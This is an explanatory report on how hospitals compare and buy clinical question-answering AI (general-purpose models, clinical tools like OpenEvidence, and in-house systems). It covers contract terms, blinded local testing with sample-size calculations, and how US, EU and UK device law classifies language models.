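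The clearest published prices are for AI scribes, which write up notes from a recorded consultation. Baumgart, Hayward and Mitchell (2026), in *Berta*, put the price of commercial scribes at $99 to $600 per physician per month, or roughly $1.2 million to $7.2 million a year for 1,000 physicians. They built an open-source scribe for Alberta's public health service, where 198 emergency physicians used it for 22,148 sessions in eight months. A scribe is a simpler product than a system that answers clinical questions. The saving from not buying a commercial scribe also has to cover the engineers who maintain the open-source one.

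Hospitals may also outgrow the systems they build. In OpenAI's January announcement, John Brownstein, chief innovation officer at Boston Children's, said that a custom system had let his hospital move quickly, and presented ChatGPT for Healthcare as the way to extend AI to more staff. OpenAI was promoting its own product, but it is plausible that custom systems are hard to expand, since a small team can run a pilot more easily than it can support a whole hospital.

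Doctors at a hospital with a private model don't necessarily use it to make decisions about patients. Dana-Farber, a cancer centre in Boston, introduced a private version of GPT-4 for administration and research but prohibited its use in direct clinical care. Stanford Medicine Children's Health offered its internal tool mainly to non-clinical staff, and an early study found that the most common request was to polish text, according to 24x7.

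| | General-purpose model with an agreement | Clinical tool | Hospital's own system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | ChatGPT for Healthcare | OpenEvidence inside Epic | Duke's Scout |
| Price | Negotiated | Free with advertising, or a fee | Model use, plus staff to build and run it |
| Sources | Supplier's medical search and the hospital's policies | Licensed journals and guidelines | Whatever the hospital connects |
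| Who controls changes | Supplier, unless the contract limits it | Supplier, unless the contract limits it | Hospital, until the supplier retires the model |

Insurers rarely affect the choice between general and specialised models, because answering a doctor's question is normally part of a visit and has no fee of its own. Better benchmark scores for either kind of model would not change that. Medicare, the US federal insurance programme mainly for older people, does pay for software that checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading them, because it produces a test result for a particular patient that the clinic can bill for. A product can still affect what insurers spend. In March 2026 OpenEvidence added a feature that suggests billing codes for a visit, and a hospital might count higher billing as a return on the product while an insurer saw it as a cost.

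### What rankings leave out

Benchmark scores and physicians' ratings cover only part of what a hospital gets. Citations, for example, used to distinguish clinical tools, but ChatGPT for Healthcare now supplies them too. A citation is useful only if the cited passage supports the claim, which a buyer can check by opening the references for 50 answers. A product with rights to the full text of a guideline has an advantage because an abstract often leaves out the dose or the exceptions.

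Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician at Georgetown University Hospital, told Spichak that he gets better answers from OpenEvidence than from frontier models, partly because of its references and a layout designed for clinicians. He also said that following its every recommendation for every patient would be "crazy" and a waste of resources. Most rankings miss this cost. An answer that lists six sensible tests can earn full marks for completeness, but a hospital then has to pay for tests that a good doctor would have skipped.

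OpenEvidence's models take from under five seconds to five minutes to answer, so a high score for the slowest is irrelevant to a doctor using the fastest between patients. A hospital should time the whole process, including logging in and finding the reference. UpToDate Expert AI declined 19 of the 100 queries at NYU, so a buyer also needs to know which of its own doctors' questions a product would decline and where those doctors would turn next.

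A link to patient records saves typing and may prevent omissions that spoil an answer, such as a forgotten kidney problem. But the system may select the wrong part of the record or miss the relevant note, and benchmarks that supply a tidy case description do not test whether it finds the right information. In OpenAI's September announcement, UCSF Health's chief executive, Suresh Gunasekaran, described his organisation as a pilot partner still working with frontline teams to validate the Epic link, which is more cautious than switching it on everywhere.

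### Contract terms

The most useful public source of sample contract clauses is the *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a US coalition that includes hospitals, insurers and device makers. The clauses are suggestions for lawyers to adapt.

On privacy, the sample contract forbids the supplier to train any model on the hospital's data without written consent, and gives the hospital ownership of both the questions and the answers. CommonSpirit Health dropped the supplier of its AI scribe during contract renegotiations because the supplier couldn't meet its requirements on patient data, according to AHA's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026). By contrast, under its published terms for businesses that use its API, dated March 2024, OpenEvidence (2024) may use customers' content to develop its services unless they opt out. The terms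 also forbid customers to enter protected patient information, so a health system that connects the product to its records needs a different agreement.

Buyers may be most mistaken about liability. Published terms give little support for a common reason for preferring a clinical tool, which is that its supplier will be accountable for the answers. OpenEvidence's 2024 API terms limit its total liability to $100, describe the service as for general educational purposes, and require the customer to defend the company against claims arising from use of the service. EBSCO, which publishes the clinical reference DynaMed, also disclaims liability for AI output in its *Terms of Use for DynaMed, DynaMedex, Dynamic Health, DynaMed Decisions* and tells users not to rely on that output alone. A large health system can negotiate better terms, and OpenEvidence has separate terms for individual clinicians,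 but a hospital should not assume that a supplier will be accountable for a product's answers just because the product is labelled as medical.

Even the council's sample clauses on liability need care. One limits the supplier's total liability, with exceptions for data breaches, intellectual property infringement, privacy violations and gross negligence, but not for an ordinary wrong answer that harms a patient. Another makes the supplier cover claims arising from AI output if the hospital used the product properly, but it also allows a cap. The hospital's lawyers should settle which clause prevails before the hospital signs.

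Suppliers also change their products. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, points out that the product a hospital approves may not be the one it is using six months later, while traditional reviews happen only at signing and renewal. OpenEvidence replaced its default model in September 2026, and its API terms let it change the service without notice. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends 30 days' notice of model changes, a test environment, the right to delay or reject an update, and a way to return to the earlier version. A company that runs one service for everyone may be unable to keep an old version for one hospital, but it should at least give notice so that the hospital can repeat its tests before the change.

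The right to test should have its own clause. The council's sample language treats "performance benchmarks" as confidential, so a hospital that signed it unchanged might not be free to publish a comparison or share the results with other hospitals. An exception for safety findings and the hospital's own test results would fix this.

### A blinded comparison on local questions

A hospital can find out fairly cheaply which of two products its own doctors prefer. The choice of questions matters most, because questions from one product's users may favour that product, as the two rival 2026 studies suggest. The hospital should therefore collect questions before doctors choose a tool. It could pick shifts at random in each department and ask the doctors on duty to write down everything they want to look up, including things they would normally ask a colleague or pharmacist.

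If that is too much work, the hospital can draw equal numbers of questions from each product's logs and from a neutral source, such as requests to its library. Either way, it should set each specialty's share in advance and sample randomly within each specialty, so that nobody can choose questions that favour one product. It also has to remove details that identify patients. Requests to draft or translate text belong in a separate comparison, because a product that answers medical questions well may still write poor letters.

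Staff then put each question to both products on the same day, using the settings doctors will have. They record the versions, remove logos, put the references in a common format and show the two answers side by side in random order. A doctor from the relevant specialty chooses the better answer or calls them equal. Staff can leave refusals unedited, so that the doctor decides whether a refusal is better than the other product's answer. Afterwards, staff can check whether the blinding worked by asking the doctors to guess which product gave each answer.

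The number of questions depends on how small a preference the hospital wants to detect. Let p be the true share of decided pairs, meaning those not called equal, in which doctors prefer one product. The number of decided pairs needed is approximately

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p)))² ÷ (p − 0.5)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of announcing a winner to 5% if the products are equally good. The 0.84 provides 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a preference of size p if it exists. For a 60:40 preference, the calculation is

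n = (0.980 + 0.412)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 194.

For 55:45 it is

n = (0.980 + 0.419)² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 783.

Ties increase the number of questions a hospital needs. In Feng and colleagues' study, doctors rated OpenEvidence and GPT-5.5 about equal on accuracy in 40% of comparisons. At that rate, a hospital would need about 324 questions (194 ÷ 0.6) to get 194 comparisons without a tie. Each comparison should use a different question, because three doctors rating the same 65 questions do not provide 195 independent results.

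Suppose doctors call 130 of the 324 pairs equal and prefer product A in 116 of the other 194. Product A's share is 59.8%, with a 95% interval of about 53% to 67%. At ten minutes a pair, the rating takes 54 hours of doctors' time, which most large hospitals can spare. Detecting a 55:45 preference would take about 1,305 questions and 218 hours. A preference that small is unlikely to matter more than the price or the contract, so there is little reason to look for it.

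Large differences take far fewer decided pairs to detect. In Feng and colleagues' study, OpenEvidence led GPT-5.5 on accuracy by 75:25 among the decided pairs, and about 29 such pairs would usually be enough to detect a lead of that size. A hospital comparing all three purchasing options has to make three comparisons, each of which could produce a false winner. Dividing the 5% chance of a false winner between them raises the number of decided pairs needed to detect a 60:40 preference to about 259 per comparison.

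### Rare but serious errors

A preference test is a poor guide to safety, because doctors can prefer a fluent answer that leaves out a vital warning. The hospital should have reviewers check every answer separately for serious errors, but finding none is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

If r is the true rate of serious errors, the chance of seeing none in n answers is (1 − r)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

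(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n.

If 100 answers contain no serious errors, the upper limit on the serious error rate is 2.95%. At that rate, a hospital whose doctors asked 1,000 questions a day would get about 30 serious errors a day. The best system in Wu and colleagues' benchmark had a similar rate of potentially severe errors, 2.9%, so 100 answers without a serious error would not show that a product was any better. Bringing the limit below 1% takes 299 such answers, and below 0.1% almost 3,000. If reviewers find one serious error in 100 answers, the limit rises to 4.7%.

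Comparing two products' error rates is harder still. When reviewers check separate answers from each, the number needed per product is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ × (1 − r₁) + r₂ × (1 − r₂)) ÷ (r₁ − r₂)².

A hospital would need about 1,140 answers from each product to distinguish a 2% rate from a 4% rate with the same 80% power. Giving both products the same questions may reduce that number somewhat, but few hospitals could check so many answers alone. Ten hospitals could do it with 114 questions each, if their contracts let them share results.

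A single hospital can still look for dangerous faults by choosing hard questions, such as those about doses in kidney failure or drugs in pregnancy. The results would show where a product fails but not how often it makes mistakes in everyday use. After the purchase, reviewers can keep checking a random sample of answers each month, which adds to the total number checked and may reveal unannounced changes to the product.

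### Guidance and independent testing

Hospitals can get plenty of advice on how to manage AI but much less on which product is better. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit with thousands of members, issued guidance on privacy, security, bias and reporting safety problems. The guidance is non-binding (Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*). It calls for appropriate local validation (Healthcare Innovation, *Joint Commission, CHAI Publish Guidance on AI Development*), and a blinded comparison would be one way to provide it.

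In May 2026, CHAI (2026) published more detailed playbooks in eight areas, including managing outside suppliers. CHAI also has a template for a "model card", on which a developer records a product's intended use and possible risks, as ESG Dive reports. The Joint Commission then launched a voluntary certification for hospitals. It covers an organisation's oversight, monitoring and training, but does not certify individual AI products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. A certified hospital with excellent procedures could therefore still have chosen the weaker product.

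CHAI had planned to fill this gap. At the end of 2023 its leaders proposed a national network of assurance laboratories to test products independently before hospitals used them, and its chief executive, Brian Anderson, later spoke of about 30. In October 2024 he told reporters that two would be running by the end of the year, but members were still asking who would pay, who the customers would be and how laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest. The plan collapsed in early 2025, as Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* describes, but CHAI did not announce a change of direction until June.

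Anderson now calls the laboratories a misstep and says that hospitals mainly wanted help with monitoring products they already had. One well-funded hospital told him that overseeing a handful of models was costing it millions of dollars a year. In October 2025 senior officials in the Trump administration attacked CHAI and ruled out making taxpayers fund such laboratories. The plan had already ended months earlier, but their opposition makes a revival with federal support unlikely for now.

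The remaining testing efforts are separate and incomplete. BeeKeeperAI, a company that works with CHAI, tests heart failure algorithms on anonymised data from two medical schools without handing the data to the developers. This method suits models that predict an outcome already in the record, but it would be harder to use for free-text advice, which doctors need to judge. ARISE, the Stanford and Harvard network behind Wu and colleagues' benchmark, does test advice, but its full test depends on suppliers' cooperation. Selanikio told Spichak that medicine lacks a framework for continually comparing medical products with general ones and with each other.

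Some US states are setting up sandboxes, or controlled settings for trying out AI, while federal regulation stalls. In *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, Hughes (2026) reports that Anderson, the CEO, sees the lack of proof that products work as a bigger obstacle than policy. Sandboxes could help provide that proof if participating hospitals used the same questions and published all their results, including poor ones.

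NHS organisations in England follow more formal purchasing rules. NHS England's Digital Technology Assessment Criteria call for evidence from suppliers on clinical safety, data protection, technical security, compatibility with other systems, and usability. Two further safety standards apply, DCB0129 to manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 to organisations that use it. An NHS hospital that builds its own system may have to meet both. These rules require buyers to document and control risks, but they do not rank products, so an NHS hospital would still benefit from a local comparison.

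### The case for each option

A general-purpose model with a health-data agreement suits a hospital that wants one product for many kinds of work. The same subscription can help a doctor think through a difficult case, a nurse simplify a leaflet and an administrator draft a policy. The NYU ratings support this choice for the mix of queries clinicians typed into such a system. The hospital needs staff who can configure the model safely, and it should test the configured version rather than rely on the public version's scores.

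A clinical tool is the better choice where doctors mainly need quick answers from sources they trust, and Feng and colleagues' results support this choice for such questions. It is also easier for a small hospital with few technical staff, particularly when the supplier charges nothing. A free product still needs a proper contract and a check of its answers. Staff time for training, integration and monitoring may cost more than a licence would have.

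Building a system makes most sense for a large organisation with its own engineers and a need that suppliers don't meet, such as searching its own records in a particular way. The organisation controls the instructions, the sources and the timing of updates, and can try a different base model without retraining its staff. But it also has to do work that a supplier would otherwise do, including testing the system after every update. According to TechTarget, Vishwanath, Oermann and colleagues go further and suggest that hospitals develop models using their own data, and use general-purpose models alongside them for less sensitive tasks. Their hospital's success with Lang1 supports developing models for prediction, but not necessarily for answering clinical questions.

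Many hospitals won't need to choose just one product. Cedars-Sinai is a customer of OpenAI and also gives its clinicians OpenEvidence. Rodman's approach of using OpenEvidence for drug doses and a general-purpose model for tricky cases is a sensible starting point, which a hospital could test by analysing its blinded comparison separately for each type of question. A hospital that uses both will have to manage two contracts, check two sets of updates and advise staff on what to do when the answers conflict. Even when the answers agree, the second may not be an independent opinion, because the two products may run on similar base models or cite the same outdated guideline and so make the same mistake.

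## How current law classifies general and clinical language models

To classify a product, a regulator starts with the purpose for which the maker offers it. US law calls this the intended use, and EU and UK law call it the intended purpose. If the purpose is medical, the product is usually a medical device, and its maker has duties that other software companies don't. In one clearance letter, the FDA (2025), the US device regulator, lists registration, truthful labelling, a quality system and the reporting of adverse events. Many devices also need the agency's permission before sale.

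The US definition of a medical device covers anything "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease, as quoted in Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. How a model was trained is not part of the definition, so a general-purpose model that a company offers for diagnosis may fall under device law, and a medically tuned model may not.

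### Purpose, claims and training

The UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), gives the clearest examples in its July 2026 guidance on AI scribes and similar products, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). A scribe that summarises a consultation for the clinician to check is not a device. Another scribe that does the same thing is a device because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes".

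A disclaimer does not stop a product with a medical purpose from counting as a device. In a third example, the maker says that its scribe only summarises, but the product has an "insights" button that suggests diagnoses and treatments. The maker also warns on screen that the feature isn't intended to replace traditional diagnosis. The MHRA still counts this product as a device, because the maker has built and advertised a feature with a medical purpose.

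The same reasoning applies to training. If a company tunes a model on thousands of consultations so that it spells drug names correctly, and sells it only for writing summaries, the product is not a medical device because it has no medical purpose. A company that offers an untuned general-purpose model on a website advertised as identifying visitors' diseases is selling a medical device.

Training can still be evidence of purpose. The MHRA's *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) says that models developed or adapted for specifically medical purposes are likely to be devices, while models directed only at general purposes, whose developers make no medical claims, are unlikely to be. For example, a company that had tuned a model to diagnose skin cancer would struggle to argue that it had no medical purpose. US rules similarly let the FDA consider a product's design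 and how a company sells it, as well as the company's own statements.

The law also separates a base model from the products built on it. In *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), written ahead of an advisory meeting, the FDA said that developers generally don't intend current foundation models to be devices. Another company may then build a device from such a model. In the FDA's example, one foundation model could underlie both a program that finds tumour tissue in biopsy images and a chatbot that discusses the pathology report. Each product would need its own assessment.

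### The US exclusion for decision support

Taken literally, the US definition would cover a great deal of software that doctors use to look things up. In 2016 Congress excluded some of it through the 21st Century Cures Act, as the agency explains in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software for decision support is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory diagnostic devices, or patterns and signals from equipment such as a heart monitor.
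2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record, published studies or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on the software.

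The source for the first condition is *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, and the source for the fourth is *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington. A guide by the CITI Program, a training organisation, summarises all four. The exclusion is for software that advises professionals, and the guide adds that software for patients and caregivers generally counts as a device.

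The conditions apply to each function of a product, so one chat window can contain some functions that meet them and others that don't. The table gives the likely result for five functions that a company might offer.

| Function offered | Condition that matters most | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a doctor what a guideline recommends for a condition | Fourth | Excluded if the doctor can check the source |
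| Suggest several treatments for a particular patient, with reasons and references | Fourth | Excluded if the doctor can review the reasons |
| Suggest treatments for that patient with no explanation | Fourth | Device |
| Interpret an uploaded chest X-ray or heart tracing | First | Device |
| Suggest treatments directly to the patient | Third | Device, if the maker intends this use |

The fourth condition, which concerns the basis for the recommendation, is the hardest to apply to a language model because nobody can follow the billions of calculations behind an answer. A doctor can still review the basis if the answer sets out the relevant facts about the patient, the guideline passage and the steps from one to the other. If that explanation is inaccurate, the doctor is reviewing the wrong basis.

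Whether doctors actually do the checking also matters. The MHRA runs a programme, AI Airlock, in which companies work through regulatory problems with the agency. Its *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* warns that people may check a consistently accurate system less carefully as they get used to it. The US condition depends on what the maker intends and makes possible, so a tool could meet it even if busy doctors had largely stopped opening the references.

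### What changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these conditions. The revision changed how the agency plans to apply the statute, but not the statute itself, which only Congress can change.

The change that matters most for chatbots concerns software that gives one recommendation instead of a list. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* reports that the FDA still regards such software as technically a device, but now says it will use "enforcement discretion". This means it does not intend to enforce the device requirements if the software satisfies the other three conditions and some further requirements. For example, a doctor might ask which antibiotic to give for a simple bladder infection, and the system might name one and cite the guideline. If the software meets those requirements, its maker no longer has to add alternatives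 to the answer to avoid FDA enforcement.

Enforcement discretion is less secure than an exclusion, because the product is still legally a device and the FDA could withdraw the policy without Congress. The FDA has changed its position quickly before. An industry group petitioned against the 2022 guidance in February 2023, and the FDA rejected the petition in January 2025 and defended its position. A year later, according to the National Law Review, it loosened some of the same positions, with the heaviest edits to its reading of the third condition.

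The FDA commissioner presented the revision as a way to promote AI innovation. But Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that neither this guidance nor the wellness guidance issued with it specifically mentions artificial intelligence. The agency issued both without asking for public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size. Chen (2026) reports in *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software* that a revised version replaced the decision support guidance on 29 January, so the text may have changed again.

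The wellness guidance covers a separate exclusion, under which software that encourages a healthy lifestyle is not a device if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA also does not regulate some low-risk wellness products that might otherwise count as devices. Since January, this policy has included products that measure blood glucose, blood pressure or oxygen saturation if they meet the agency's criteria, as another article in the National Law Review explains.

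How the law classifies blood glucose software depends heavily on its purpose. Dexcom makes over-the-counter glucose sensors, and in 2024 it added a generative AI feature that turns users' readings into personalised wellness recommendations. The company said the feature did not need FDA review, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. Software that used the same readings to recommend an insulin dose to a patient with diabetes would have a medical purpose and would need review.

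### OpenEvidence, hospital assistants and ChatGPT Health

OpenEvidence fits the US exclusion well when it answers a general question from the literature, because its users are verified clinicians and its answers include references. The case is less clear when it is linked to a patient's record and makes a recommendation for that patient. The exclusion still allows this, but the doctor must be able to review how the patient's details led to the recommendation, as well as the literature behind it. If OpenEvidence also interpreted ECGs, that function would fail the first condition, however good the references were.

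The educational purpose stated in OpenEvidence's API terms probably has little effect on how the product is classified, because the company sells it to hospitals for use with patients and the FDA can take that into account. The same test applies to UpToDate Expert AI and OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare. There is no legal reason to treat OpenAI's product differently because it comes from a general AI company.

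Whether a hospital's private assistant, such as the GPT service at NYU Langone, counts as a medical device depends on how the hospital sets it up. If staff use it to draft letters and shorten documents, its purpose is administrative. If a clinician asks it for advice about a patient, that does not by itself make the underlying general-purpose model a device. But if the hospital adds instructions for recommending treatments, connects patient records and tells its doctors to use the system for clinical decisions, it has given the system a medical purpose. The hospital would then have good reason to check the system against the four conditions, as a company would.

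A hospital can also narrow a system's purpose by restricting its use. Dana-Farber's ban on using its private GPT-4 in direct clinical care supports the view that the system is an office tool. The ban would be weaker evidence if the hospital also placed a button for treatment suggestions beside each patient's record.

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, is a part of ChatGPT for the general public, so the exclusion for professionals' decision support does not apply. Users can connect their medical records and wellness app data. OpenAI says the product is meant to support medical care and is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Its legal position therefore rests on the claim that it has no medical purpose. The wellness exclusion covers topics such as sleep and exercise.

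That claim is plausible when somebody asks for help preparing for an appointment, but less so when they upload blood results and ask what is wrong, particularly as the product is designed to use personal records. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at recognising urgent cases, which is close to a claim about triage. Under the MHRA's guidance, such claims and features could outweigh a disclaimer. In the US, MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots are currently outside the FDA's remit. But no law exempts chatbots as such, so a chatbot could still meet the definition of a device if the company selling it promised diagnoses.

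### UpDoc

McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a company called UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what the company described as the first medical device software to use patient-facing language models. According to the FDA's records, the clearance is much narrower than the approval of an AI doctor that the announcement seems to describe.

The clearance (K253281) dates from 23 December 2025 and covers software that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The company's summary, attached to the FDA's letter, gives the software's common name as "drug dose calculator". A doctor first sets up the patient's plan, including the type of insulin, starting and maximum doses, blood glucose targets and rules for changing the dose. The patient then reports readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by typing into the app or talking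 to the "UpDoc Agent". The software calculates the next dose from this information, based "solely" on the doctor's protocol.

The software applies similar rules to symptoms and does not try to diagnose them. If the doctor's plan covers a symptom, the software may lower the dose, or lock and tell the patient to seek medical attention. If the plan does not cover the symptom, the software always locks and gives that instruction. This design prevents a language model from offering a reassuring explanation, as it might without these rules.

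UpDoc took the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The company compared it with d-Nav, an older insulin calculator with the same intended use. Patients enter data into d-Nav with a keypad, whereas UpDoc adds voice and chat. The company submitted software and cybersecurity tests and studies of whether people could use the product safely, but did no clinical testing.

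Neither the letter nor the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions a language model. The evidence for one comes from the company's announcement and a patent. In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, the consultancy Innolitics assumes that the announcement refers to K253281 and infers the device's design from these two sources. The patent describes a language model that conducts the conversation and fills in specific items of data, while a clinical algorithm sets the dose. On this reading, the device's dosing follows a fixed protocol.

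The conversation can still affect the dose. Suppose the target range is 80 to 130 mg/dL and a patient reports a reading of 115, but the system records 150. The protocol would apply its rules to the wrong number and might raise the dose. By default the software limits each change to 20%, so a dose of 20 units could rise to at most 24, unless the doctor had set a different limit. This limit reduces the harm from a single mistake but does not prevent it. The decision summary gives no error rate for spoken readings, which would be the most useful figure for judging the language model's part in the product.

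The clearance also includes a plan for later changes, which lets UpDoc add features such as new languages or insulin products without a new application. Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose. The plan does not list replacing the language model. Under the general rule in the FDA's letter, UpDoc would need a new application if a new model could significantly affect safety.

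UpDoc's announcement seems to conflict with a MedTech Dive article published three months later, in September 2026, which quotes UpDoc's chief executive. The article reported that no medical device on the market uses generative AI "in a regulated way". A spokesperson for the US health department told the publication that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none yet that used generative AI.

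The discrepancy most likely comes from the FDA's definition. In its 2024 paper, the FDA used "GenAI-enabled device" for a device in which generative AI is integral to the output or functionality. UpDoc's output is a dose, which the protocol calculates, and patients can enter their data without talking to the agent, so the FDA could reasonably say that the language model is not integral. But UpDoc lists conversational data collection among the key differences from d-Nav, so one could also argue that the model is integral to the product's functionality. Alternatively, the FDA may have left UpDoc out of its count because the application did not describe a language model. Neither the agency nor the company has publicly explained the discrepancy.

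On either explanation, UpDoc is a precedent for using a language model to collect information for a fixed medical calculation. Other companies can learn little from it about how the FDA would judge a model that chose the treatment itself. It is also not evidence for or against medical tuning, because the FDA's decision did not depend on what sort of language model conducted the conversation.

Products in which generative AI would produce the medical finding are still awaiting authorisation. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA has granted "breakthrough" status to tools from Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports, and to a pathology tool from Modella AI. This status can speed up a review but is not permission to sell. All of these tools analyse medical images, so the decision support exclusion does not cover them, whether their base models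 are general-purpose or medical. The FDA (2026) is also consulting on how to evaluate such devices, through a discussion paper published in August.

### When a general model behaves like a device

Classifying products by intended use works well for a blood pressure cuff, which does the same thing whoever buys it, but a general-purpose model may give medical advice that its developer never meant to offer. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman and colleagues (2025) tested how well instructions could prevent this. They gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 the FDA's criteria for decision support that is not a device and told the models to stay within them. Both models still readily gave device-like advice, especially in emergencies. The FDA guidance then in force treated urgent advice as a device function, partly because a doctor has no time to review the basis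 for it.

GPT-4 and Llama 3 are now old, and newer models may follow such instructions better. The study also doesn't show that either model was legally a device, because their developers had not offered them for this purpose. It still shows that a model doesn't always behave as a company instructs it to.

The FDA has noted that when it is unclear what a generative model might produce, it is hard to confirm the limits of a product's intended use, which the agency needs to know to judge the product's risk. The MHRA found in its AI Airlock programme that products based on language models can change significantly over time through the model's behaviour alone, so a product may come to operate outside its intended purpose without any change to its label.

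Under the MHRA's 2026 guidance, unintended outputs and misuse do not by themselves give a product a new purpose. But the MHRA expects makers to design products that behave consistently with their stated purpose, and to consider what a reasonable user would expect from the way the product looks and works. Under this approach, a single invented diagnosis would be a fault in a scribe, but a scribe that regularly suggested diagnoses, in a space on the screen that seemed made for them, would be much harder to defend as an office tool.

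Participants in a February 2026 MHRA workshop, *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, thought that a product's actual function and risks should ultimately decide its status, whatever its maker said it was for. They also thought wording mattered, because "You may have this disease" seemed to leave the decision with the user, while "You have this disease" seemed like medical advice. This distinction is a weak basis for a rule, because a frightened patient may respond to both in the same way and a developer can easily train a model to write "may".

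One of the workshop's cases was Nu, a health coach from the digital health company Numan, which is currently sold as a wellness product. Numan planned to have it explain users' blood test results. The participants thought that Nu would approach the boundary once it began interpreting a person's own medical data to manage, diagnose or treat a condition. A recommendation to walk 10,000 steps a day is lifestyle advice for most people, but participants felt that it could be medical advice for a patient taking obesity medication.

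ChatGPT Health raises much the same issue on a far larger scale. The workshop report, which does not represent MHRA policy, also describes how a company that restricts its product to the approved purpose may lose users to a general-purpose chatbot that answers everything. The participants therefore recommended that unregulated models stop giving medical advice. That would remove the unfair competition but also deprive people of useful information, including people with no doctor to ask.

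### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also classifies software by its intended purpose, which is the use the maker describes on the label, in the instructions, in promotional material or statements, and in the clinical evaluation. Medical purposes include prediction and prognosis as well as diagnosis and treatment.

The EU regulation has no equivalent of the four US conditions, so a tool can be a device in Europe even if its reasoning is open to review. In *Snitem* (2017), decided under earlier legislation, the EU's Court of Justice held that software was a device because it used a patient's data to detect drug interactions, contraindications and excessive doses, even though it only informed a doctor's decision. EU guidance excludes software that performs a simple search or that does not act for the benefit of individual patients. A search engine for medical papers would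 therefore probably not count as a device, but a clinical tool that read a patient's record and recommended a drug probably would.

The regulation also tends to treat software that counts as a device more strictly than US law does. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess products in class IIa or above before they are sold. A company cannot avoid this assessment by showing that its base model is general-purpose.

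EU hospitals can make and use a device in-house without the usual certification under certain conditions. One is that no equivalent product on the market could meet their patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance. A hospital that wanted to build its own version of a commercial clinical tool would have to explain why the commercial one wasn't good enough.

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds two sets of duties, one of which applies to developers of general-purpose models. These developers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply whether or not anyone uses the model in medicine, and meeting them does not show that a model gives good medical advice.

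The other set applies to high-risk systems, and most medical AI is classified as high-risk through device law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a device, or a safety component of one, and needs a notified body's assessment. The Act also lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control data quality, keep records and make human oversight possible. If a company builds a class IIa clinical tool on GPT, OpenAI is responsible for the model duties and the company is mainly responsible for the device and high-risk duties.

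Further training does matter in one part of this scheme. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model may become the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used in the original training. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁴. Ordinary medical fine-tuning uses far less than that. The test counts only the amount of training, so the same amount of tuning would have the same effect whether the subject was tax law or cardiology.

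The timetable and details are less settled than this structure. The AI Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply to devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until August 2028 at the latest for products such as devices. In December it proposed changing the device rules to put some software in lower classes and leave more of the regulation of AI devices to device law. Under both proposals, intended purpose would still determine whether software is a device. Suppliers need to check the amended texts for the dates and classes that apply to them.

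### The United Kingdom

The EU's device regulation applies in Northern Ireland. Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, under which the MHRA has judged language models by their purpose and the claims made about them since March 2023.

The rules may exempt more reference tools than Rule 11 might suggest. The MHRA says decision support software may fall outside the definition of a medical device if it only provides reference information and the professional ultimately relies on their own knowledge. One of its examples of a device is a product that analyses a patient's test results and suggests diagnoses with little or no reasoning. Whether a tool like OpenEvidence counts as a device could depend on whether it is offered for looking up evidence or for diagnosing patients. The MHRA's approach resembles the fourth US condition, but the UK has no statutory list of conditions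 for companies to work through.

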